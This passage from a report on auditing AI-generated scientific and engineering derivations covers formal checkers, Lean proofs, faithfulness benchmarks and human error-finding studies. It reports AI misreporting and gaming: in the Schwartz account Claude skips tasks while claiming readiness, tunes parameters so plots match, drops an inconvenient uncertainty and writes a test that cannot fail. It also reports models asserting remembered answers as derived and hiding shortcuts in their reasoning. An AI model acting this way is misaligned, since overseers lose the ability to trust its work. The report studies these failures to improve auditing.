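| above hm | h⁴m⁴/d⁵ | 1/4 |

The three totals add up to log m + 3/4, which is less than 1 + log(m²) for all m ≥ 1. This argument also uses dominant balance, but with a proof for each range instead of a check at one solution.

The result limits how fast S grows but does not give an accurate value for S. When m is 100 and h is large, S is about 4.1, the three approximations add up to 5.4, and the bound is 10.2. O-Forge searches for a suitable constant between 1 and 10,000, although 2 was large enough for all the examples. An engineer who needs an error below 2.5% would have to include that tolerance in the claim.

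Khaitan and Ganesh didn't test circuits, but the same idea fixes the amplifier's GBW formula if we split it into two cases where the upper pole equals a0/b1. If the pole is higher, GBW is roughly a0/b1. If it is lower, GBW is roughly the square root of the product of a0/b1 and the pole. For an amplifier with high gain and a distant zero, each formula is too high by at most about 27% on its own side of the split, with the largest error at the split. For the earlier amplifier with a gain of 1,000 and poles at 1 and 100 radians per second, the second formula gives 316, close to the true 308, whereas a0/b1 gives 990.

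A bad split can't produce a false proof, because Resolve fails to confirm one of the parts. But the model also translates the user's request into a formal problem, and a mistake there could lead to a proof of a different statement. Resolve returns only "true", without a proof that another program could check. Khaitan and Ganesh also tried about a hundred other problems, some as easy as a geometric series, and call the method robust but don't give a success rate.

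### Labelling the assumptions in a chain of steps

O-Forge requires a precise claim as input, but agents' derivations usually mix calculation with prose. Several systems try to separate the two so that software can check as much as possible.

In *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites its reasoning as labelled steps. A COMPUTE step contains an expression, which a program evaluates to check the stated result. An ASSUME step introduces a premise, and a DEDUCE step draws a conclusion by a named rule. A second model judges ASSUME and DEDUCE steps, since a program usually can't. When a step fails, the original model receives a report of which step failed and why, and can try again up to five times.

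With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, VeryTrace raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 83.3% to 90.0%, which is two more problems out of 30. On robot route-planning tasks, success rose from 60.3% to 89.3%. Running the calculations added only a little to the planning score. A version in which a model judged everything still scored about 87%, so most of the improvement in planning came from the structure, the judging and the extra attempts. On the competition, that version scored 83.3%, the same as without VeryTrace. When checking other models' solutions to school mathematics problems, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the wrong ones and rejected 11.4% of the right ones.

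The amplifier's dropped term shows what this kind of check can miss. The calculation 1/40 = 2.5% is a COMPUTE step and passes. "Gf ≈ G2" is an ASSUME step, which the judging model checks for consistency with the problem. It is consistent, because nothing in the problem rules it out. But the derivation needs Gf to stay near or below G2 in every design the solver might choose, which is a much stronger requirement.

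One of VeryTrace's prompts may make this worse. To avoid bias, a model first lists the problem's assumptions without seeing the reasoning. The next stage's prompt then tells a model to add any other assumptions the reasoning uses. An unsupported assumption can therefore end up on the list the judge checks it against.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to state what each step assumes. Each step has a context (the given facts and earlier conclusions), an explanation (the implicit assumptions and background knowledge) and a conclusion. Another model translates these into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the context and explanation. If it doesn't, the model rewrites the step before continuing.

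This would work well for the dropped term. Given only K ≥ 40, a solver could find a counterexample such as K = 40, G2 = 1 and Gf = 4, so the step would fail until the model added Gf ≤ G2 to the explanation. A judge would still have to decide whether that added condition is acceptable.

Hu and colleagues tested older and smaller models on logic puzzles, science questions and tax rules, not derivations. GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 71% to 78%, but its score on one of the eight benchmarks fell from 62% to 55%. On the tax problems, they also tried each half of the check separately.

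| Check used on the tax problems | Gain for GPT-4o-mini | Gain for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Are the premises acceptable? | 10.7 points | 11.0 points |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 12.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Both | 12.9 points | 10.7 points |

Checking the premises improved the answers about as much as checking the logic. The baseline was a single attempt at each problem, so some of the gain from either check may come from the extra attempts.

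Translation into logic is a weak point of all such systems. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a theorem prover to check reasoning steps and beat prompting-only methods by more than 42 percentage points. Most of the remaining failures came from the translation. The system also retried a translation if the resulting verdict contradicted the known answer, which isn't possible for a new derivation.

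A less demanding approach uses no solver. In Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues' *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025), the model lists the assumptions a problem needs, marks each one as supported or missing, and then solves it using only the supported ones. With the small model Mistral-7B, this beat ordinary step-by-step prompting by 4 to 8 percentage points on three sets of school mathematics problems. The largest reported gain, 45 points, is over a voting method that often did worse than ordinary prompting. The gains were marginal for the more capable Phi-3.5.

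Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that no unsupported assumption can enter the answer if the audit is perfect, but the model audits its own work, so it could miss the same assumption twice. The audit also forbids outside knowledge, so an engineering approximation would often fail it, since a problem seldom states that one transconductance is smaller than another. The prompt then allows a conditional answer, which is the right kind of answer for a design formula.

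### Proving a step in Lean

A proof assistant removes the need to trust a model's judgement about whether a step follows. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) illustrates this with the kinetic energy of a particle in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. It defines a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. Kinetic energy is ½mv², and Lean accepts a short proof that it is never negative. Nobody can create a particle of this type without proving that its mass is positive, so the condition can't be omitted.

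A theorem about the amplifier's dropped term could take the following form. For all real numbers with G1 > 0, Gf ≥ 0, K ≥ 40 and Gf ≤ G2,

G1·Gf/K ≤ G1·G2/40.

The proof is short. Because K is at least 40, Gf/K is at most Gf/40, which is at most G2/40 because Gf ≤ G2. Multiplying by G1 gives the result. Without the premise Gf ≤ G2 the theorem is false, and Lean would reject any attempted proof. Lean would also require anyone who applied the theorem to a particular design to prove that Gf ≤ G2 there, whereas White-Op relies on the agent to remember its hypotheses.

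Stating an approximation in Lean also requires defining what it means. "GBW = G1/Cm" is not exactly true, so a theorem has to specify how close the two sides are and under what conditions. Krippendorf and colleagues expect this process to expose missing conditions in physics.

Few circuit results are available in Lean so far. *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory* (2026) derives a transfer function from a circuit's governing equations and presents this as a first step towards a shared library. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) reports that Lean's main mathematics library still lacks some of what is needed for control theory, which deals with feedback and stability. Such gaps are quickly becoming easier to fill, because language models now write Lean proofs well. Krippendorf and colleagues find the models weaker at choosing definitions,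 and Lean can't check whether a definition is the right one.

### Assumptions that formal proofs exposed

The clearest case of an error comes from particle physics. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) tried to formalise a widely cited 2006 paper on when a theory with two Higgs fields is stable, and found an error that invalidates the paper's main theorem. Krippendorf and colleagues, who include Tooby-Smith, describe the practical effect more mildly, saying that the stability condition misses edge cases and is insufficient in a marginal one. Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error found in a physics paper through formalisation. The 2006 paper was one of the first that anyone tried to formalise, so others may well contain similar errors, though one case can't show how many.

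Some of the omissions are small. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) examines a textbook lemma in system identification, the fitting of models to measured signals. The textbook doesn't mention that, for random noise, the lemma's condition holds with probability one rather than for every possible sequence of noise values. The difference would rarely matter to an engineer.

*Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) applies Lean to the Seiberg–Witten solution, which describes the low-energy behaviour of a certain quantum field theory. Physicists trust the argument for this solution, but nobody can yet prove it from first principles. Douglas wrote its physical assumptions as eight named hypotheses and used Lean to prove what follows from them, along with some classical mathematics. Douglas considers this a good way to check derivations by AI, whose typical error is now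 an invented assumption presented as a derived result.

One hypothesis was false as first written. Textbooks describe a symmetry that, in the simplest case, multiplies a field φ by i, so φ returns to its original value after four applications. But the theory's states are labelled by a quantity u that behaves like φ². Multiplying φ by i changes the sign of φ², so u returns to its original value after only two applications. The usual wording doesn't clearly distinguish φ from u, and Douglas noticed the problem only when trying to verify the hypothesis.

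Other hypotheses were true but restricted nothing. One was meant to restrict the form of a series, but it constrained a coefficient so little that any function would satisfy it. Lean accepts a premise that is always true. For the amplifier, an equivalent would be "GBW equals c·G1/Cm for some number c", which holds for every amplifier if c can differ between designs. Douglas's remedy is to check whether each hypothesis could be satisfied trivially.

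Numerical tests didn't find all such problems either. One set of proposed mathematical axioms passed 62 numerical checks at 40-digit precision, but a language model told to look for faults then found three gaps in the statements. One axiom, for example, guaranteed that a suitable value existed at each point but not that the values joined up smoothly, which sampling individual points couldn't reveal.

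### Whether the premises describe the system

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its premises and definitions. Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish this from two things Lean can't check: whether the formal statement captures the intended physics, and whether the assumptions suit the real system.

The formal statement can misrepresent the physics without anyone noticing. *FormalScience* (2026) gives an example from quantum mechanics, the expression ½(q − ip)(q + ip), where q and p are the position and momentum operators. The Lean version declares q and p as complex numbers, which can be multiplied in any order, so the expression equals ½(q² + p²). Because order matters when multiplying the operators, the expression should equal ½(q² + p² − 1) in the usual units. A proof about the numbers can be valid and still miss the −1, which is a purely quantum effect.

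The amplifier example has the same problem. An agent could prove in Lean that GBW is within 10% of G1/Cm for every design that satisfies a full list of hypotheses. The theorem would be true of the ideal blocks, but it wouldn't reduce the model error described earlier, because the proof wouldn't show that the equations leave out the gate-to-drain capacitance.

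## What a person can learn by reading the reasoning

Someone still has to decide whether a derivation's premises fit the real system, and an engineer usually does this by reading what the agent wrote. That text may be readable but not support the answer, or it may support the answer but not show how the model reached it. For example, an agent could recall the formula G1/Cm from its training data and then write a sound derivation that doesn't show where the formula came from.

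An engineer can check such a derivation without knowing how the model found it. If each line follows from the ones before it and the conditions hold, the formula is right, even if the model guessed the answer and worked backwards. People also leave out their false starts when they write up derivations.

The history matters when the reader has to take something on trust. If an agent writes that it simulated 20 designs and all of them agreed with the formula, checking the algebra can't confirm that the simulations took place. If it tried ten sets of assumptions and reported only the set that gave the expected answer, the agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. The history also helps the reader predict whether the agent will repeat a formula on a circuit where it's wrong.

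Training can make a model's written reasoning a worse guide to what the model did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental training run that accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Correct answers that the derivation doesn't support

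The best models answered nearly every problem in QFT-Bench correctly. Liu and colleagues also looked for correct answers with derivations that don't justify them. They call these responses "unfaithful", though they tested only whether the derivation supports the answer, not whether it shows how the model reached it.

Claude Opus 5, again the judge, was instructed to compare the final answer with the model's own derivation and to ignore whether the answer was right. It could label a response as faithful, unfaithful, or too short to assess. The table gives the main rules.

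| Counts as unfaithful | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Two mistakes that cancel | A typo that affects nothing later |
| A sign or factor changed by assertion to match a known result | A skipped step that involves no contradiction |
| A calculated value replaced by one from the literature | A side remark that the result doesn't depend on |
| One result derived and a different one presented | A slip that the model notices and corrects |

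The unfaithfulness rate is the share of a model's correct answers that have this label. It averaged 7.2% over the 39 models, or about four answers for a model with 60 correct answers. Llama models had rates of roughly 20% to 40%, while several of the strongest models had rates close to zero. Within a family of models, the rate fell fairly steadily as accuracy rose.

One example comes from Claude Opus 4.6. The problem was to derive the central charge of a two-dimensional theory, a number c that roughly measures how much the theory contains. The answer depends on a parameter λ. The model's working led to

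c/2 = λ² + (λ − 1)² − 2λ(λ − 1).

The right-hand side is the square of λ − (λ − 1), so it always equals 1, and c would be 2 whatever λ is. The model then referred to careful sign tracking "which many references confirm" and wrote

c = −12λ² + 12λ − 2,

which is correct. It showed no calculation connecting the two. The model probably remembered the answer, because this formula gives −26 at λ = 2, one of the best-known numbers in string theory.

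A reader can find the gap without knowing any string theory. Substituting λ = 2 gives 2 on one line and −26 on the next. In another of the paper's examples, Llama 4 Maverick calculated a matrix entry as 28h² + 8h, then used 8h² + 4h without explanation. Setting h to 1 gives 36 for the first expression and 12 for the second. The second expression was right, so the final answer was correct.

If the remembered formula is wrong for a new circuit, the derivation above it won't prevent the error, because the model has stopped using that derivation.

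A faithful derivation can still lack a condition. The judge would probably have accepted White-Op's first GBW formula under these rules, because it followed from its derivation, even though it lacked the condition on the upper pole. The judge also can't mark a bare answer as unfaithful, although that kind of answer is the least useful to an auditor.

The 7.2% is a rough figure because the judge is a model. The three experts who checked the benchmark's marking almost always agreed with the judge on correctness, but only 73% of the time on faithfulness. A second judge, GPT-5.6, did slightly worse on both. If 93% of derivations were faithful, a judge that called every derivation faithful would agree with the experts 93% of the time. The experts' sample of 60 responses wasn't limited to correct answers, so the comparison isn't exact, but a judge with 73% agreement can't measure a rate of 7% very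 precisely. The agreement figure also doesn't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient. The fall in the rate as models become more capable is easier to believe, since the differences between model families are large, but a stronger model's mistakes may be harder for the judge to see.

### An expert audits a three-day draft

In an account Anthropic published in March 2026, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. When electrons and positrons collide, particles spray out, and a number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the spray. Physicists can predict how often each value occurs, except near a kink in the distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, where the standard approximations fail. Physicists usually correct this with resummation, which adds up the largest terms from every order of the approximation.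 Schwartz wanted Claude to do the resummation for the shoulder and write the paper.

He chose a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student, one he was confident he could solve himself. He allowed himself only text prompts. He couldn't edit files or paste in his own calculations, though he could pass on work by GPT and Gemini.

The three models first agreed on a plan with 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote a file for each task and a summary for each stage, and it read its earlier summaries before starting new work. Schwartz found that Claude worked better with results it could look up than with results it had to keep in a long conversation. The files also let him compare the draft paper with the notes behind it. When he told Claude to go through the files one by one, it often found formulas in the draft that didn't match them.

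The first pass took about two and a half hours, but Claude skipped half the tasks in the first stage and wrote that it was ready for the next. By the end of the third day, Claude had written a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots that agreed with simulation, and Schwartz then read it properly.

| What Claude produced | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Plots that matched expectations | Claude had adjusted parameters to make them match |
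| A band showing the uncertainty of the prediction | Claude left out one of the three sources of uncertainty because it looked too large, then smoothed the curve |
| The central formula | Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it |
| Documents "verifying" that the formulas had the right limits | They contained coefficients that weren't in the paper |
| A rule for how low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter | Claude asserted that the change was linear, but a derivation showed that it was quadratic |
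| Code for the final prediction | Claude used a simplified formula that gave the expected limit automatically |

The most damaging mistake was in the central formula, which splits the prediction into separate factors for the initial collision, the jets of particles and the low-energy radiation. Everything later in the paper depended on this formula. It looked natural, and Schwartz missed the mistake at first. He then needed hours to confirm that the factor for the jets was wrong. Claude fixed it after he pointed out the error and told it to derive a new jet factor from first principles.

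One test of the code could not fail. In the simplified version, the prediction was an ordinary formula multiplied by a resummation factor. Setting that factor to one always returns the ordinary formula, so agreement in this limit was no evidence that the rest of the calculation was right.

Schwartz found the errors by questioning terms that looked odd, such as a stray ln 3, and by having Claude redo suspicious steps from scratch and write out every calculation in more detail than the paper needed. He also named the standard cross-checks in his field, such as whether the result reduces to the known one when the resummation is switched off. Claude hadn't known which ones to use. Each check revealed mistakes in the equations or the code and took Claude about five minutes, where a student might have needed two weeks.

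Asking Claude to check its own work helped only up to a point. It tended to find one error and stop, so Schwartz repeated the request until it found nothing new, but the central formula was still wrong. Claude also produced the plot with the partly invented uncertainty band after this apparently clean check. The final, correct plot looks much like that one, so nobody could have told them apart by eye.

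Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. The models caught each other's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude couldn't. In a few cases, though, all three missed the same terms. They couldn't account for a leftover log(4π), which comes from the convention physicists use to subtract infinities.

Other evidence also suggests caution about having a model read the reasoning. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 proofs of two difficult olympiad problems, although all 48 had critical errors. Its verdicts were right 85% of the time, but every proof it accepted was wrong. It still accepted flawed proofs when it was given a correct solution or when the majority of five verdicts was used. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and a late-2026 model would probably do better.

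The calculation took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a student. About a week of the two was spent getting the results right, far longer than the first pass took. An expert who couldn't have done the calculation alone might not have found the wrong formula. This evidence comes from one project with one model from late 2025, and nobody has independently counted the remaining errors.

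### How well people find mistakes

Schwartz's project doesn't show how often a typical reader would catch a mistake. Controlled studies can measure this by planting known errors, but they have used much easier material.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 undergraduates model-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Each person saw ten solutions of four to seven steps, in one of four formats, and had to say whether each was correct and where any error was.

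| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram linking the values | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The three interactive formats also summarised the problem and gave each variable its own colour. The differences in time between individual formats weren't statistically significant. The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, so at least some of those results are almost certainly misprints.

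Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution as incorrect would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. The scores are therefore weak evidence about false alarms. Students who read plain text missed between 18% and 29% of the errors, depending on how they judged the one correct solution. They were undergraduates checking grade-school arithmetic with no time limit.

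Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, reached a different conclusion about format. Their 50 participants read GPT-5's reasoning about arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles in six formats, and some of the reasoning contained a planted error. The table shows four of the formats.

| Format | Faulty step found | False alarms on correct reasoning | Chosen as favourite |
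|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then a solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Participants found the most errors in plain text, but slightly more of them preferred the version with a plan. They most often rated the version written as a series of smaller problems best for locating errors, but it led to the most false alarms.

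Each false-alarm rate rests on only about 25 readings, because each person judged each format once in this part of the study. The gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is about two false alarms versus five, which could easily be chance. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could notice an error by remembering a correct version. This may help explain why they did so much better with plain text than the students in the other study.

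The two results conflict less than they seem to because the studies tested different changes. Zhou and colleagues kept the same steps and made it easier to follow a value from one to the next. The formats that Lim and colleagues tested changed the reasoning, adding plans or templates that a reader also had to check. This suggests keeping the text of a long derivation plain and making the links between its steps visible.

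*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers were true. They worked faster with a model's explanation than with the source document alone, but they relied on the AI more and were worse at detecting its errors. Passages retrieved from the source also saved time and made people rely on the AI less.

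However, a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no more over-reliance with explanations than without them. Participants could see the evidence and often used it to recognise a persuasive but misleading explanation. Together, these studies suggest that readers do better when they have something besides the explanation to compare the answer with. For an amplifier, that could be the full transfer function or the simulator's own output.

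None of these studies involved an engineering derivation, and there appears to be no controlled study that did. Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and false premises, which a reader can point to, whereas the most serious mistake in engineering may be a condition that the text never states. Engineers know more than undergraduates recruited in class, which should help them, but they also have to read many more than seven steps.

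### What an auditable derivation should contain

An engineer can audit a derivation more easily if the agent keeps a record for each hypothesis. The record should state the hypothesis as an inequality, the range of values over which it must hold, the step that uses it, the test, its result, and what result would refute the hypothesis. The table shows these records for two approximations from White-Op's amplifier. K is the gain of the first stage, and the error limits in the last row are illustrative.

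| Entry | Dropping the direct path's term from a0 | Ignoring the upper pole in the GBW formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Gf ≤ 0.025·K·G2 | Upper pole ≥ 2·GBW |
| Range | K of at least 40, with Gf and G2 anywhere within the solver's limits | Gain above 1,000, with a load of 10 picofarads |
| Step that uses it | Replacing a0 with G1·G2 | Setting GBW equal to a0/b1 |
| Test | Compare predicted and simulated low-frequency gain | Compare predicted and simulated GBW, and simulate the upper pole |
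| Result | A difference of 0.01 dB in each of two designs | 1.06 MHz predicted and 0.94 MHz simulated, with the pole at 2.18 MHz |
| What would refute it | A permitted design where the gain is off by more than 2.5% | A permitted design where the predicted GBW is more than 15% too high |

Two claims need testing. The first is that a particular design satisfies the inequality, which anyone can check by substituting the design's values. The second is that the inequality is strong enough to keep the formula accurate for every permitted design. The table's results come from only one or two designs, so they are weak evidence for the second claim. This is obvious when the range is written next to the result.

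The reader can use the entry for the step to see what to redo if the hypothesis fails, and to decide where to start when time is limited. In Schwartz's project, nearly everything depended on the central formula, so checking it was a better use of an hour than checking the plots.

Before running a test, the agent should record what result would refute the formula, so that it can't choose a test that any formula would pass. If the agent had needed to name a result that would count against Claude's simplified code, it would have found that the limit it was checking couldn't produce one.

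The result itself should come directly from the program that produced it, with the code and settings, because agents have sometimes reported numbers that no program calculated. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using agents in economic theory, gives the general rule that verification should come from a source that "the prover cannot satisfy by agreement". A simulator that the agent can't change meets this standard. A second language model meets it less well, because a fluent argument can lead it to agree.

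The agent should also say whether it derived each formula, took it from a named source or assumed it. This would have helped with the central charge, which was remembered, and Schwartz's central formula, which was borrowed, because both were presented as derivations. Schwartz tried to enforce something similar by banning phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" when they stood in for missing steps. Claude had to show the calculation or admit that it didn't know. Schwartz found that such written instructions helped only a little, so a reader shouldn't treat the label "derived" as proof.

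The record also needs the units, conventions and complete component values, so that a reader can check the numbers by hand. The poles published for White-Op's first design made such a check partly possible.

Some systems already keep part of this record. *ReasFlow* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for applied mathematics that searches its own derivations for implicit assumptions and loose bounds before an expert sees them. The agent stores proof sketches and experiment logs in a workspace where the expert can inspect and edit them. The researchers relied mainly on a language model to review the finished papers, so the high scores don't show how many errors were left for a person to find.

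Nobody has tested whether a record like the one in the table helps engineers find more mistakes. The record adds structure, and readers in one of the studies above liked structured reasoning but were no better at checking it. A neat row for every hypothesis could make a derivation look more thoroughly tested than it is, so the record should show clearly where a result is empty.

A record also won't include a condition that the agent never considered. To find one, the reader has to look for quantities that ought to affect the answer but don't appear in it. For example, the formula G1/Cm omits the load capacitance and the strength of the second stage, which together set the upper pole. An engineer who notices this can ask how large the load could get before the formula fails, then simulate an amplifier with that load.
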